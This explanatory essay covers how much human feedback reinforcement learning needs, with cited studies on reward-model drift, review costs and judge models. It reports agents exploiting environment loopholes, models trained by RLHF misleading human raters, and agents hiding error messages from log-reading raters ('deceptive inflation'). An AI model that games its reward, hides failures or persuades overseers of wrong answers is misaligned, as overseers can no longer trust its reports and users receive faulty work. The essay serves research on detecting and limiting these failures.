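Checking beforehand also misses faults that only a capable agent will find. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained a system to work as an organisation of agents, audited its environments before the run but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during it. Some of the faults came from well-known public sources, so any developer who trained on those sets as downloaded would have had the same faults. One set returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another kept the correct repair in the project's history, where an agent could look it up. A third lacked the programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

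One way to find faulty rewards early is to have an agent look for ways to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used such an agent to attack its coding environments before training. The agent found many loopholes that had not appeared in earlier runs and that the usual cleaning had missed. The developers closed these loopholes and ran the agent again, repeating the process until it could no longer find a way to cheat in any environment.

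Having an agent attack the environments before training takes advantage of how thoroughly agents search for loopholes, and it costs far less than finding the loopholes through users. But it guarantees only that the environments withstand an attacker as good as the one the developers used. The model in training keeps improving and may make millions of attempts, so it can still find loopholes the attacker missed. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 therefore kept auditing after training had begun.

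## How much human judgement learning needs, and whether people can supply it

An agent that searches training environments for loopholes can find ones nobody had thought of, but a person still has to decide which behaviour counts as cheating. Raters' preferences, users' complaints and reviewers' verdicts are also human judgements. A learning agent may keep needing new judgements, because old ones become less useful as it learns.

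### Why old judgements go out of date

A reward model is most reliable on behaviour similar to what people have judged. Suppose people give answers of 100, 200 and 300 words scores of 7, 12 and 15. A reward model that fits a straight line to these scores might predict 7, 11 and 15, which is close. But it would predict 35 for an answer of 800 words. If people's real scores follow $8x - x^2$, where $x$ is the length in hundreds of words, they would give that answer 0.

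Before training on the reward model, the system writes no 800-word answers, so people have none to score. Training then pushes its answers towards longer lengths, where the reward model's predictions are worst. A few human scores for long answers would help much more than another thousand for short ones.

### Backflips and endless volleys

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the first clear demonstration that a modest amount of human judgement could train agents on complex tasks. Their raters watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. If $\hat r(A)$ is the total reward that the reward model gives clip $A$, the method assumes that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

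$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}.$$

If the reward model predicts total rewards of 2 and 1 for two clips of behaviour, the probability that a person prefers the first is 73 percent. The method also assumes that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, and this lowers the figure to 71 percent. It trains the agent and the reward model at the same time, as does Leike and colleagues' later proposal.

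Christiano and colleagues trained agents using people's comparisons of short clips of the agents' behaviour. With 700 comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Raters needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time and covered less than 1 percent of what the agent did. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, although nobody had written a reward for backflips.

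Christiano and colleagues then tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Early clips probably showed plenty of missed balls but few winning shots, so the reward model would have learned little about scoring. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout learning.

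### Correcting a reward that is mostly right

When an agent learns a reward from scratch, people have to judge things that a designer could have written down. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the designer's faulty reward. Its method, ITERS, trains an agent for a while and shows the user the ten episodes with the highest reward. The user marks any unwanted stretch and explains what is wrong with it. ITERS then generates 10,000 variations on each marked stretch, keeping the feature the user objected to and randomising the rest. A network learns from these to recognise the behaviour, and ITERS penalises the agent for it in the next round.

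In the simplest test, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step forward, but turning on the spot is free. Reaching a goal four steps away gives $1 - 4 = -3$, so the agent spins forever. Correcting this took an average of three marks. A stock-ordering task needed about four, and a driving task, where the agent could change lanes too often in many different ways, needed 123.

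These figures count only the marks, but a user would have looked at 300 to 500 episodes, at ten episodes a round for 30 to 50 rounds. The tests also used a program in place of a person, and it gave exact explanations. In the stock task, it objected to more than five orders in a week, and a designer who could state that rule could have put it in the reward. The tests therefore don't measure how many marks a person with a vaguer complaint would need.

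Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask only for comparisons. They add a learned correction $g$ to the designer's proxy:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

In each round, the user compares runs by the agent with runs by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, training is designed to leave the rewards for that pair unchanged. If not, training mainly lowers the reward for the run the user disliked, because reward hacking usually exploits something the proxy rewards too highly.

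On the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks from Pan and colleagues' study, and on a small gardening puzzle, this method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a reward from scratch. It usually needed far fewer comparisons. But the researchers simulated the comparisons, because experts would have cost too much. Each comparison covers two complete runs, and a run in the insulin task contains 5,760 decisions.

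The repaired rewards for traffic and the epidemic kept working when the researchers trained agents on them for longer. In the insulin task, longer training eventually made the agent worse again, so a repair that works at first can stop working as training continues.

### What fresh judgements can repair

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested regular refreshing of the reward model with a small language model. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, using a larger model in place of human raters. They then trained a new reward model on these preferences and trained the language model on it. After one round, the score the larger model gave fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. The score stayed positive after four rounds, although the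 gains shrank after the third and the language model still exploited the reward model to some extent.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they kept all earlier judgements and restarted the language model from its original version each round. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, it failed to recover after exploiting the reward a second time. New judgements had improved the reward model, but the language model still had the habits it had learned from the old reward model. Correcting a reward late may therefore require going back to an earlier version of the agent, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

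Developers can also make better use of the judgements they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests a method that retrains the reward model on the original preferences every few updates, giving more weight to outputs that the current system produces more often than the original one did. This improved results in summarisation and chat. In the word-count example, the method would give more weight to the longer answers. A line through the scores for 200 and 300 words predicts 18 points at 400 words, which is closer to the true 16 than the original prediction of 19. At 800 words, the line predicts 30 points, but the true score is 0. Reweighting therefore helps near the edge of the old data, but developers still need new judgements for outputs unlike those already judged.

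In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a grader writes critiques and an automatic scorer rates them. To keep up with the grader as it changes, the scorer learns from a limited set of human-labelled examples at each training step before rating critiques for the rest of the data.

Refreshing labels isn't always worthwhile. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers trained a language model to predict its own behaviour and periodically updated the correct answers, since training could change that behaviour. The updates added 25 to 60 percent to the training time and brought no benefit, because the model's responses had hardly changed. These labels came from the model, not from people, but the same reasoning applies to human judgements. How often they need replacing depends on how much the agent's behaviour has changed, so a developer should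 measure that first.

### What reviews cost as tasks get longer

Christiano and colleagues found that raters could judge a clip in seconds, and that for longer clips the time needed grew roughly in proportion to length. Suppose the same holds for an agent that does office work, and that a reviewer needs 1 minute for every 10 minutes of the agent's activity. Suppose also that the agent works for 12,000 hours in total and people review 1 percent of its tasks.

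| Length of a task | Tasks done | Tasks reviewed | Time per review | Total review time | Time to review 720 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72,000 | 720 | 1 minute | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 8 hours | 1,500 | 15 | 48 minutes | 12 hours | 576 hours |
| 5 days, day and night | 100 | 1 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 8,640 hours |

If reviewing a task takes 12 hours instead of one minute, 12 hours of review produces 1 judgement instead of 720. A company that tracks only the share of work reviewed would not notice the drop, because those 12 hours cover 1 percent of the work in both cases. To keep getting 720 judgements, the company would have to pay for more than four working years of review, and the agent would have to do over seven times as much work to produce that many tasks.

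Suppose one task in 100 contains a certain fault. A random sample of 720 tasks will almost certainly include it, a sample of 15 has a 14 percent chance, and a single task has a 1 percent chance. If the fault occurs in only one task in 10,000, even a sample of 720 has just a 7 percent chance of including it. Long tasks delay feedback, and by the time someone has reviewed five days of work, the agent may have trained on many other runs.

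Choosing which outputs people review can work better than sampling at random. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random, and it can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends reviewing outputs that earn an unusually high reward but do poorly on independent checks. This is a better way to look for reward hacking if the developer has an independent check.

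### Raters persuaded of wrong answers

Reviewers also have to reach the right verdict. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human preferences (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and another wrote programs. The researchers paid people for correct verdicts and gave them 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program. For the questions, they tried one reward model made for the task and a general one trained on public preferences between chatbots.

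| Task | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward made for the task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. When the reward was made for the task, people judged outputs less accurately than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the errors weren't due to laziness. Those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the reviewer wrote.

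If reviewers accept 48 percent of faulty work, as they did with the programs, the 15 reviews in the table above have only about a 7 percent chance of catching a fault that occurs in one task in 100.

### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that mistakes in the training set-up caused much of this effect. The program cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to roughly 500 before giving them to the model. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. The model could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't identify one, so persuasion was the main way to earn reward.

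Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that reasoned before each answer, and full passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again, the model learned little but still didn't hack the reward, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the other question-answering experiment, the tests with people, or the programming experiment, in which the program cut about a third of the problem descriptions short.

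*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortening texts is common in this kind of training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because a person with little time can't check a long article either. A reader objected that the 2024 paper had presented its set-up as standard practice. The objection is fair, because the paper didn't mention that the texts were shortened or that the passage was withheld.

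The human results still show that people accept many wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue well. The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces such a model. It also suggests giving the judge enough information that finding the right answer becomes the easier way to earn reward.

### Raters who see only the log

Raters of long tasks rarely have all the information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that works in a computer terminal while its rater sees only a log of the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent succeeds in half its attempts. A success leaves a clean log, and a failure leaves an error message unless the agent suppresses it. The rater thinks the agent suppresses 10 percent of its errors, so when the log is clean, the rater puts the probability of success at $0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) \approx 0.91$.

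If the rater's score is this probability, an agent that shows its errors averages about 0.45 and one that hides them all averages 0.91, even though both succeed equally often. The paper calls the second policy deceptive inflation because the rater consistently overestimates how well the agent did.

A more suspicious rater creates a different problem. Suppose the rater now gives a clean log only 0.5. The agent can prove a success by printing pages of detail, which earns 0.8 (1 for the success minus 0.2 for the nuisance of reading them). It learns to print the details, although the user would have preferred a silent success. The paper calls this overjustification. Letting raters inspect the installed software would solve both problems, but asking them to be more careful solves neither.

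### Models that judge in people's place

A language model can judge far more behaviour than people can. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model replaces the human raters and compares stretches of an agent's behaviour throughout training. Whenever the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all stored experience. This keeps the judgements up to date with little human effort, but any consistent mistake by the language model becomes part of the reward.

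*RLAnything* (2026) uses still less human judgement by training the reward model alongside the agent. The reward model judges each step several times and is rewarded according to whether its verdicts agree with an overall estimate of the step's quality. That estimate is based on both the task's outcome and the repeated verdicts. People only have to define success for the whole task. However, the verdicts can agree and still be wrong, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that agents and graders that adapt to each other may end up with the same blind spots.

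Developers usually check a grader by measuring how well it agrees with people, but Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows why this can mislead. Their automatic reward checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another, but people's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness. The grader was good by the usual standard, but it covered only simple cases, as the reviewers' own tests usually did, and the model learned to pass such tests with faulty programs.

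A better test is to compare a grader with experts who have enough time, especially on outputs from a system trained against that grader. Mahmoud and colleagues came close by checking their two rubric judges against a panel of leading models, but the panel included no human experts.

Written principles let people judge answers in advance. A developer writes a rule such as "do not give medical advice without mentioning its risks", and a model applies it to every answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* treats principles, prompts and thresholds as parts of the reward function, and advises developers to document each version. Documentation makes them easier to inspect than a thousand ratings. But the model applies a rule even where the developer would have made an exception.

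The remaining option is for a person to make the final judgement with help from models, which can divide up the work, write tests, criticise an answer or argue against each other. Model-written tests might have helped with the faulty programs, since Wen and colleagues' reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests for problems that came with 34 tests on average. But they point out that researchers have seldom tried such help on errors that mislead people. Wen and colleagues did try an automatic detector based on a model's internal activity. A similar detector had found deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than chance on the programs that had fooled their reviewers.

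| Substitute | What people still decide | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Grader trained on human judgements | Which examples to judge, and when to collect more | Whether each new output is good |
| Grader trained on task outcomes | What counts as success | Whether each step was acceptable |
| Written principles | The rules and their relative importance | Whether a rule suits the case at hand |
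| Person assisted by models | The final verdict | Much of what evidence to look at |

### How far a little human data goes

Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. Christiano and colleagues' experiments support this for simple games and simulated robots. Their schedule for asking people questions also suggests that longer training could need proportionally less human data. They asked half as often each time training doubled in length, so each doubling needed the same number of new judgements. If 1,000 judgements take an agent from one million steps to two million, another 1,000 take it to four million. The schedule works only while the agent's behaviour changes more and more slowly. In an open-ended environment, an agent may discover a new strategy late in training, and people then have to judge behaviour unlike anything they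 have seen.

The saving was also smaller in money than in hours. At the prices Christiano and colleagues give, an Atari agent cost about \$25 in computing and \$36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, and a doctor's time would cost far more.

Silver and Sutton's health assistant would get much less feedback from each person. A user who rated it once a week would need more than 13 years to supply as many judgements as one simulated robot needed. A company can pool ratings from many users, but then the assistant learns mostly what users in general like. Cursor avoids the shortage because programmers react to Composer all day, but it collects billions of tokens for each training cycle, which is not a small amount of human data.

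The claim is most convincing when people can quickly see whether the agent did well and can keep judging it as it changes, or when an exact checker makes most human judgements unnecessary, as in AlphaProof. It is least convincing for an agent that works alone for days and then reports on its own work. A reviewer can judge few such runs and may see only what the agent included in its report, and the amount to review grows with each week of autonomous work.
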